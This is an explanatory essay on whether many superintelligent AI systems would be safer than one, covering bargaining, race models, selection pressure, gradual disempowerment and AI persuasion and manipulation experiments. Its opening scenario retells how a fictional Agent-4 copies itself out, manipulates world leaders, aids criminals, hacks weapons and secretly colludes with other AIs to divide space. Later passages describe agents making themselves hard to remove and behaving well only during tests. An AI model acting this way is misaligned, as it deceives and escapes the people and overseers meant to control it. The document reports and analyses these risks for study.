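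China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to computers around the world. In November it publishes itself on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they have grounds to distrust it but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It offers them military and economic help, says they can switch it off whenever they like, and tells the more corruptible leaders that they can also use it for personal gain. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers countries that accept inspections a share of 15% of its AI computing power. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, do not.

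Agent-4 then creates demand for its own services by helping criminals and terrorists, which frightens governments into giving it control of their cyberdefence. It works with Deep-2, Deep-1's successor, to run tens of thousands of fake accounts that stir up anger at the United States. Agent-4 also gains influence over weapons in several countries, openly in some and by hacking in others. Even so, the two systems estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. The estimate will soon fall, because the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3.

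In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre. The American government is tempted to ignore further threats and keep going, but Elara-3 persuades it to retaliate on a small scale and be ready for a deal. When the larger war doesn't break out, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50%, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will manage 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government's trust.

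The systems then need an arms-control treaty to keep the balance of power from shifting while they build an enforcer. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger system. By the end of 2028, an AI called Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the treaty. It also enforces the division of space, which Elara-3 has disclosed to the White House but the other two have concealed from their host governments. The agreement lasts, and in later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AI advisers had traded them away.

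The 50/25/25 split looks strange for systems with a 10% chance of winning. In the bargaining formula, they could get 75% only if the other side valued avoiding the war at 65% or more of everything at stake. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why it might. Elara-3 cares about the people who would die, and both it and the people it represents would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. The split would also make sense if people care much more about Earth than about distant galaxies. Earth and a quarter of space might then contain most of what they want, and the two other systems would be asking for things that people value little. An AI system that cared less about human deaths than Elara-3 does would have got either a larger share of space or a war.

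### What the scenario can show

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks its months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty are a little too fast and too optimistic. He still takes the pattern seriously because it often appears in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. He also thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have started.

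The main author, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, was unsure whether the deal would hold. He chose the version in which it does largely because that was easier to work out. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many countries' interests, but both ran into problems. He was surprised that his ending nearly matched one branch of *AI 2027*, and does not know whether this reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. Since he borrowed the enforcer from that earlier scenario, the similarity is weak evidence that rival systems would build one.

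Several technical steps are uncertain too. American inspectors can recognise Agent-4 on a foreign server only because Elara-3 has helped to invent a way of identifying it that Agent-4 cannot defeat, and the authors say this might not exist in time. The methods for verifying the treaty work only because people in the story had invested in them earlier. One reader doubted that four hospital deaths caused by a faulty AI update would help to turn the public and Congress against the AI companies, as they do in the scenario. The reader thought that people would forget such an accident within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change opinion that much.

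A detailed story doesn't show how likely its ending is. If it had 20 steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 12%, and few of these steps seem even 90% likely. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The tabletop exercises have the same problem, since the people who run them choose the rules and many players probably share their expectations.

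Writing out a scenario is better for finding conditions that a general argument skips. In Fearon's model, a deal needs a credible commitment. Writing out the months before the deal shows that this commitment requires special chips that take nearly a year to manufacture, and that everyone must accept a very costly shutdown until the chips are ready. The story also shows that one system can pursue all three outcomes. Within about three months, Agent-4 merges its interests with Deep-2, manipulates governments to the edge of war, and then bargains with Elara-3, using its threats as leverage.

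## Whether several systems would be safer for people than one

### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that a multipolar outcome, in which many superintelligent systems survive, would be safer for people than a unipolar one, in which one system defeats all the others. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. A single winner would then have only a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be, so people would almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

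The thought experiment does not specify how many systems must be aligned for people to be safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" but do not estimate it. The table shows the chance that enough systems are aligned if each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share that must be aligned | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
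| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | almost 0 |

As the number of AI systems grows, the share that are aligned settles near 10%. Having many systems therefore makes people almost certainly safe if an aligned share below 10% is enough to protect them. If they need a larger share, having many systems makes them almost certainly unsafe, and a single winner would be safer because it has a one in ten chance of being aligned.

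The share of systems that must be aligned depends on how much damage one hostile system can do. If aligned systems can easily block most attacks, a few of them may be enough. If any system could release an engineered disease that nobody could stop, every system would have to be aligned. In that case a single system is safer, even when alignment usually works. If each system has a 99% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are aligned is 90% for ten systems and 37% for a hundred. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, accepts that the spread of such weapons to many actors is a serious risk of a multipolar world.

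The systems' chances of being aligned are probably not independent either. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, so a flaw in one system may appear in all of them. If ten systems always succeed or fail together, there is a 90% chance that all are misaligned, and ten are no safer than one. If there is a 50% chance that one shared cause determines whether all ten are aligned, and their chances are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 38%, compared with 65% in the table.

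*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of a trait spreading from one company's AI model to others. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so later models learned from text about Sydney. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the trait spread without any of these companies choosing to copy it.

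Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares variety among AI systems to planting several strains of a crop so that one disease cannot destroy the whole field. But he also expects companies with weaker designs to copy the stronger ones, which would remove some of this protection.

The nine misaligned systems might also cooperate. They would not need a common goal, because rivals can divide the world among themselves and leave people out. But if the aligned system held a tenth of the power and the others bargained with it on equal terms, it might get about a tenth of everything for the people it represents. A certain tenth is much better for people than a one in ten chance of everything, since a small part of the resources in space could support everyone alive today. This is probably the best version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument, because the aligned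 system does not have to defeat anyone. The argument fails if the other nine can make binding promises to each other but not to the aligned system, or if the aligned system's concern for people makes it much weaker than its rivals.

### Allies and watchdogs

People might have some influence even if few systems were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare people to small states, which can affect world politics by joining coalitions. But a small state usually has something its allies want, such as a port or a vote, and people would have less to offer as machines took over their work.

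In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin argued that AI systems should be separate individuals, each with a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and that people should reward them for exposing each other's misconduct. He pointed out that societies already restrain powerful people by making them compete under common rules, in courts, markets and science. Someone who faces a very clever lawyer, for example, hires another one. Similarly, people who can't follow what a superhuman system is doing could rely on its rivals to watch it, which wouldn't be possible if a single system dominated and had no rivals.

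Registered identities would help with the problem of copying, because a system can earn or lose a good reputation only if others can distinguish it from its copies. Designing the rewards is harder, because a system rewarded for each accusation has a reason to make false ones, especially against its strongest competitor. Somebody has to judge the accusations, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario, human scientists could not tell which of two systems accusing each other was misaligned. Two systems with something to hide might also agree not to accuse each other. Brin's proposal therefore needs people who can check what the systems report, and at least a few systems that gain more from human trust than from mutual silence.

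*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would probably spend less on looking for faults in its AI than a whole industry and its users do, so an AI that tried to deceive its makers would be more likely to succeed. The essay recommends paying AI systems to find weaknesses in other AI systems.

The essay also treats the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, as a model of decentralisation, because it makes a strong whole out of breakable parts. seL4 lets each program use only the parts of a computer it has permission to use, so an intruder who takes over one program can't automatically reach the others. Vehicles protected in this way withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. However, every program depends on the same small core, and engineers have proved mathematically that this core keeps the programs apart. The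 example therefore fits a world of many AI systems under one narrow, trusted enforcer at least as well as a world without a central power. By Bostrom's definition, an enforcer that nobody could override would be a singleton.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A single system with decisive power could impose one set of values forever, which writers on AI call value lock-in. This could be a disaster even if the values seemed good at the time. If a world government had gained permanent control in 1700 and enforced the moral opinions of its day, slavery might still be legal and nobody could campaign against it. Some of today's opinions are probably just as wrong. If several systems served different values, people could compare the results and change their minds.

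*Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions that some people see lock-in as an opportunity. They hope the United States could use its lead in AI to make Enlightenment values permanent worldwide before China catches up. The essay therefore includes lock-in as an argument both for one dominant system and for several. Trying to impose even good values could provoke a preventive attack by rivals.

Palladium argues that no ruler could keep its values fixed, because values depend on assumptions about the world that a powerful ruler would soon make obsolete. Its example is liberty, which it describes as clear to Americans in the eighteenth century but ambiguous now as a result of its own success. This is plausible for human institutions, but an AI system could keep an exact record of its original goals and test each successor against it, which the people who write a constitution can't do. Even if Palladium's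 argument is right, it isn't very reassuring, because a ruler whose values changed over ten thousand years could do great harm in the meantime, and the new values might be worse.

Competition among several systems could also make a bad outcome permanent. Palladium argues that war destroys any commitment that doesn't help the combatants survive and win. Suppose systems that devote a tenth of their resources to people's welfare regularly lose territory to systems that devote nothing. Eventually only the second kind is left, and any system that changes its policy will lose too. People would be as stuck as under a dictator, though nobody chose the result. So having several systems preserves the chance to correct mistakes only if competition is mild enough that a system can devote resources to people's welfare and still survive.

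### People caught in wars and races

Even well-meaning AI systems could harm people by fighting each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humanity might become a civilian casualty of a long war that no system could win. They accept that if such conflicts were common enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single winner being aligned.

Whether several systems would be safer depends heavily on the yearly risk of war. If a multipolar world had a 1% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, its chance of surviving would fall below 10% after about 230 years. People who cared about the distant future would then have done better with a single system that had a one in ten chance of being aligned. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance of surviving would take about 2,300 years to fall that far. To stay safer in the long run, several systems would have to keep reducing the risk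 of war, perhaps with a treaty and a shared enforcer.

Competition can also cause a disaster before any powerful AI exists. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first one. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

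A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

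se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With n teams and enmity e, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The risk grows with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners helps it as much as before. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

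Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes more risks if the second team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risks. This creates an exception to the main result: if capability matters much more than cutting corners, more teams can be safer, because a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

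The model is an argument against having many developers in a race, but not directly against having many AI systems afterwards, because it assumes that the first AI decides the result for everyone. If teams expected several systems to coexist, they would lose less by coming second and have less reason to neglect safety. Believing that only one team will win can therefore make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share discoveries or merge, but a complete merger would leave one project with no competitors to restrain it.

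### Selection for ruthless systems

Competition could continue to erode safety after the race, because some kinds of AI system would spread faster than others. Hendrycks points out that natural selection can happen without genes or reproduction, as long as individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster. AI agents meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and replace those that perform badly.

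Suppose one company orders its AI agent not to break the law, while another orders its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit profitable crimes when nobody is likely to notice. Its owner makes slightly more money, so other companies copy the agent. Similarly, an agent that has made itself hard to remove will last longer than one its owner can easily switch off. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

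Safety tests might not prevent this. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests, and an AI system that recognised a test could likewise behave well until the test ended. Regulators would then be selecting for systems that passed tests, whether or not they were safe.

Hendrycks contrasts this with an optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory dominates the market, so its researchers' intentions shape almost every advanced AI system. He considers this very unlikely. Even a dominant laboratory would not end competition, since departments and individuals compete within organisations. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture campaigned to get Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was trying to get them to eat less saturated fat. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with ultimate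 power would attract people who want that power, and that the most ruthless of them would often win.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that the evolution of AI looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to copy, and they can plan ahead and choose obedient ones, even in a very competitive market. But Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

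Maarten Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he discussed a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They draw a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection happens on its own in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks such an ecosystem is further off than they suggest.

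Domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish systems. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and they choose the traits their customers want. Hendrycks notes that people reward AI systems for answers that seem right, so a system that knows more than its users may do best by telling them what they expect to hear. Human control over copying also wouldn't stop customers from choosing systems that obey them and are ruthless towards everyone else, as some people choose guard dogs.

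### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of the world even if no AI system attacked them or planned to take over. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines one way this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies start to use software that can do most of a manager's work, and those that don't use it fall behind. Soon the most automated companies trade mainly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They replace nearly all their workers, but they sell people very cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' goals differ from their own, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

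Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate fast enough to keep up. Both versions end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member from following. Critch therefore wants developers to make AI systems care about human survival, and also wants societies to reduce the competitive pressure on companies.

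But a company whose AI was aligned with its owners could automate as completely and trade as efficiently. Its profits would go to its shareholders, who could use them to buy land and clean water. Competition alone doesn't explain why these companies would let their own shareholders die. In Critch's story, the companies are already misaligned, because their real goals are networks of numbers left over from training. The disaster could also happen with aligned companies if each gained from pollution that harmed everyone and their owners couldn't agree on limits. People who owned no shares would be in danger sooner.

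Kulveit and colleagues give a more general account, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. This dependence matters at least as much as the deliberate influence of voters and consumers. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending amounts to around 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose most of their income, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need. Governments funded by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, because they don't need to tax them.

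Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that destroyed the communities that held them have tended to die out too. If AI systems could spread ideas without people, this limit would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster than people can learn to resist.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only shift the problem. Citizens would depend on the government for everything, and it would no longer need their money. If it later cut the payments, they could not strike, and if its soldiers and police were machines, they could not hope for a mutiny either.

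Gradual disempowerment is a serious problem for the thought experiment about one aligned system in ten, because it can arise even if all ten systems do what their owners ask but are aligned only with those owners. It is not clearly an argument for a single system, though. One authority could stop competition from forcing people out of their jobs and institutions, but it would also have little need for people, and they would have no other power to turn to if it neglected them.

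Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel they are losing control usually resist, and their resistance can change how a technology develops. They may act long before the harm arrives, just as a rumour can lead customers to withdraw their money and ruin a healthy bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

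Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that companies could use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and policy, and that governments with AI police could predict and prevent unrest. So resistance would probably work best early, when strikes and protests could still do real damage. Jedlička expects resistance to make the future less predictable, though he doesn't claim that it would end well, and he thinks social conflict over AI could be as disruptive as the technology itself.

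### When each side would be right

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats humanity's permanent loss of power as the catastrophe, whether one AI system or many end up with it. Ten systems that divided the world among themselves and left people nothing would be as bad for people as one system that kept everything. A single system could also protect people from each other and otherwise leave them to run their own lives. On this view, the number of systems matters only because it affects how likely people are to keep power.

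Several systems would be safer than one if their faults were mostly independent and defence were easier than attack, so that a minority of aligned systems could protect people or bargain for them. The risk of war would also have to fall over time, and people would need to keep some control that didn't depend on their labour. For example, they might own the data centres and be able to shut them down without help from another AI system.

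One system would be safer than several if developers could reliably align it and check that they had succeeded, and if any single hostile system could cause irreparable harm. People would also need to be able to revise its values, because otherwise even a small mistake could be permanent. If alignment has only a one in ten chance of working, relying on one system is very dangerous. It may still be safer than relying on many if the aligned tenth could not protect people from the rest.

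The best number of competitors may also change over time. The race model mostly favours having few developers before powerful AI exists, while the lock-in argument favours having several centres of power afterwards. Governments could in theory merge the leading projects and later divide control of the AI they build. But whoever controlled the merged project might then refuse to give up any control, so the rules for dividing it would have to take effect before the project gained a decisive lead.

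If alignment is unreliable and attack is easier than defence, people are unlikely to be safe with either one system or several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two alternatives that their comparison leaves out. Humanity could decide never to build AI systems that seek power, or it could develop ways to detect and disable them. They think the first depends partly on the strength of the economic and military incentives to build such systems, and they don't know whether the second is feasible.

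## AI persuasion of people, and what happens when the persuaders disagree

Brin's proposal that AI systems should expose each other's misconduct depends on people being able to tell which of two clever opponents is right. Researchers now have good measurements of how far a single AI system can move someone's opinion in a conversation. Fewer experiments have had two systems argue opposing sides to the same person, and their results are less clear.

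### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start.

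Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also tried a cheap method in which a second model scores at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and picks the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. A group that cannot afford to train a leading model could therefore still compete for influence over people.

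The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. But only about 81% of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked were accurate, and the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up made more of them but did not change more minds. Accuracy probably fell because models pushed to make many claims ran out of true ones.

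### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled debaters and professional canvassers. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026, and did not tell the listeners whether their partner was human. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

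| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat the coached debaters even though they had practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Among listeners who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

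The AI systems' advantage came mostly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In a separate experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

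Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on a new donation was gone after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. People who talk to an AI every day have hundreds of conversations with the same system, and nobody knows what effect those have. The listeners were also paid volunteers chatting by text with a stranger, so a trusted friend or someone speaking in person might do better against an AI than the human persuaders did.

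Knowing about the listener may give an AI system a further advantage. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports debates in which 820 people faced either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. If the odds started even, that would raise the probability from 50% to about 65%. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

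Later results make personalisation look less powerful. In the much larger experiments of 2025, it added less than half a point on average. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), personalised debate did worse than plain debate, although a mixture of personal details and statistics did better than either. An assistant that knows a user well may have less advantage over a new one than people fear. But these experiments gave the models only a few facts about each person, and an assistant with years of private conversations would know much more.

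### Tests of manipulation

A change of opinion doesn't show whether the persuader was honest. Someone who changes their mind after reading ten true facts may have reasoned well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately from opinion change. They count persuasion as manipulation only if it deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason.

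The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier of two invented funds. In one group, the model was told to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

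An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The judge found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only the goal. So a company's AI may manipulate customers even if the company only tells it to win them.

The manipulative techniques did not reliably work better than ordinary argument. On public policy, people in both AI groups were more likely than the card readers to change their minds, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly. On investments, the model told to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more opinions. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues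 conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques is a poor guide to how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by how much they manipulate changes from one task to another, so a buyer who wanted the least manipulative assistant couldn't rely on a single test score. Developers can still reduce some kinds of harmful persuasion. In tests by the research group FAR AI in August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to argue for clearly harmful positions in about a quarter of cases. In the follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so, although Google's newer model was worse than its predecessor.

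Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it monitors under its safety rules. The threshold for this ability covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory.

### What competing persuaders reveal

Competition can protect a listener even if every persuader is selfish. Suppose Marta, the water utility manager from the earlier example, has to choose between Alder and Birch, and four facts matter to her decision.

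| Fact | Alder's advantage, in thousands of pounds a year | Who wants Marta to know |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's schedules use less electricity | +40 | Alder |
| Switching to Birch means retraining staff | +30 | Alder |
| Alder's schedules wear out the pumps | −70 | Birch |
| Birch's licence is cheaper | −20 | Birch |

If Marta hears only Alder, she thinks Alder is better by £70,000 a year, and if she hears only Birch, she thinks Birch is better by £90,000. If she hears both, she gets all four facts and correctly concludes that Birch is better by £20,000. She doesn't have to be clever or suspicious, because each system benefits from revealing the facts that the other would hide.

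The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a general version of this argument in 1986. In their model, a persuader can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever it discloses. The listener decides correctly if, whenever she is about to make a wrong decision, at least one persuader would prefer the right one and can show her why it is right. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) cites their work for the finding that competition can promote disclosure.

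A suspicious listener can sometimes get the information without the competitor. If Marta knows Alder keeps a wear report for every pump, she can assume the worst about any report it doesn't show her. Alder then has a reason to show all but the worst one. This fails if she doesn't know the reports exist, and an expert system will often have information its user never thought to ask for.

Persuaders can also influence what information exists. Suppose Alder is the better system in 30 out of 100 contracts like Marta's, and she will renew only if she thinks it has at least an even chance of being better. Without more information, she never renews. Alder proposes a trial that it always passes when it is better and passes three times in seven when it is worse. Out of 100 cases, it passes all 30 in which it is better and 30 of the 70 in which it is worse. Marta knows how the trial works, so after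 a pass she gives Alder an even chance of being better, and she renews in all 60 cases. Alder hasn't lied, but it gets twice as many renewals as it would from a trial that was always right.

If Birch can run a stricter trial on those 60 cases, it will reveal which 30 are mistakes, and Marta will renew only in the other 30. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a 2017 paper by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica compared persuaders who compete with persuaders who collude, and found the condition under which competition makes the listener better informed. Roughly, each persuader must be able to add any information it likes to what the others reveal. If only Alder has access to the pumps, Birch can't run its trial, and Marta sees only Alder's.

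The argument is strongest when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out that either side can reveal everything. If Alder did better than it would with all the facts known, Birch would do worse, and so would reveal the facts. Neither can therefore gain on average by hiding anything. The paper also cites other settings in which competition reduces disclosure. AI companies' interests are rarely completely opposed, since all of them gain when people use more AI.

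### Rivals whose goals average out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, found a weaker condition that can be enough. Their user talks to several AI systems, each with its own goal, and then chooses an action. None of the systems has to want what she wants. It is enough that some weighted mix of their goals comes close to hers:

user's value ≈ w₁ × first AI's value + w₂ × second AI's value + … + constant

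The weights cannot be negative, and the same weights must work for every action and every state of the world.

Suppose a user is choosing a washing machine and cares equally about price and quality. One AI's only goal is to make her choice as cheap as possible, and the other's is to make it as good as possible. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Machine | Cheapness | Quality | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
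| Basic | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Mid-range | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Luxury | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The mid-range machine is best for her, but neither AI scores it highest. Still, giving each AI's goal a weight of one half reproduces her values exactly. If she were about to buy the basic machine, the quality AI could raise its score from 0.1 to 0.8 by telling her enough about the mid-range one. If she were about to buy the luxury machine, the price AI could raise its score from 0.1 to 0.7 in the same way. She can therefore settle on a bad choice only if nobody is able to correct her.

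The general proof works the same way. If the user did worse than she could with full information, the weighted average of the AI systems' results would also be lower than it could be. At least one system would then gain by informing her fully, so the situation would not be stable.

Now suppose that both AI systems also value the user's dependence on them as much as their original goals. A fourth machine costs the same as the mid-range one but scores only 0.7 for quality, and she needs an AI's help for every wash. It is worth 0.70 to her, so the mid-range machine is still better for her. If the fourth machine scores 1 for dependence and the others 0, each AI gives it (0.7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.85. The price AI gives the mid-range machine only 0.35, and the quality AI gives it 0.40. Both AIs therefore prefer that she buy the fourth machine, and neither gains by telling her about a better one.

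No choice of weights can fix this. With p for cheapness, q for quality and d for dependence, the mix is

½w₁p + ½w₂q + ½(w₁ + w₂)d

The user gives no value to d, so w₁ + w₂ would have to be zero. Neither weight can be negative, so both would be zero, and price and quality would drop out too. The variety of the competitors' goals matters more than the number of competitors. Adding more AIs with the same preference for dependence wouldn't help, but a third AI whose only goal was to keep the user independent would cancel that preference in the other two, even if it knew nothing about prices or quality.

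Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system's goal combines the patient's recovery with a bias towards its sponsor's drug. Since each drug has only one manufacturer, these biases cancel, and the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's. This works when the doctor is choosing between drugs, but if the patient needs exercise instead of a drug, that advice goes against every sponsor's interest and the biases no longer cancel.

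The basic result also assumes that each developer fixes its AI's behaviour in advance, that the user knows how all the AIs behave, and that one AI alone could teach her which action is best. Two other results relax some of these assumptions. In one, she reports her honest estimates and usually, but not always, picks the best option. In the other, she tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best.

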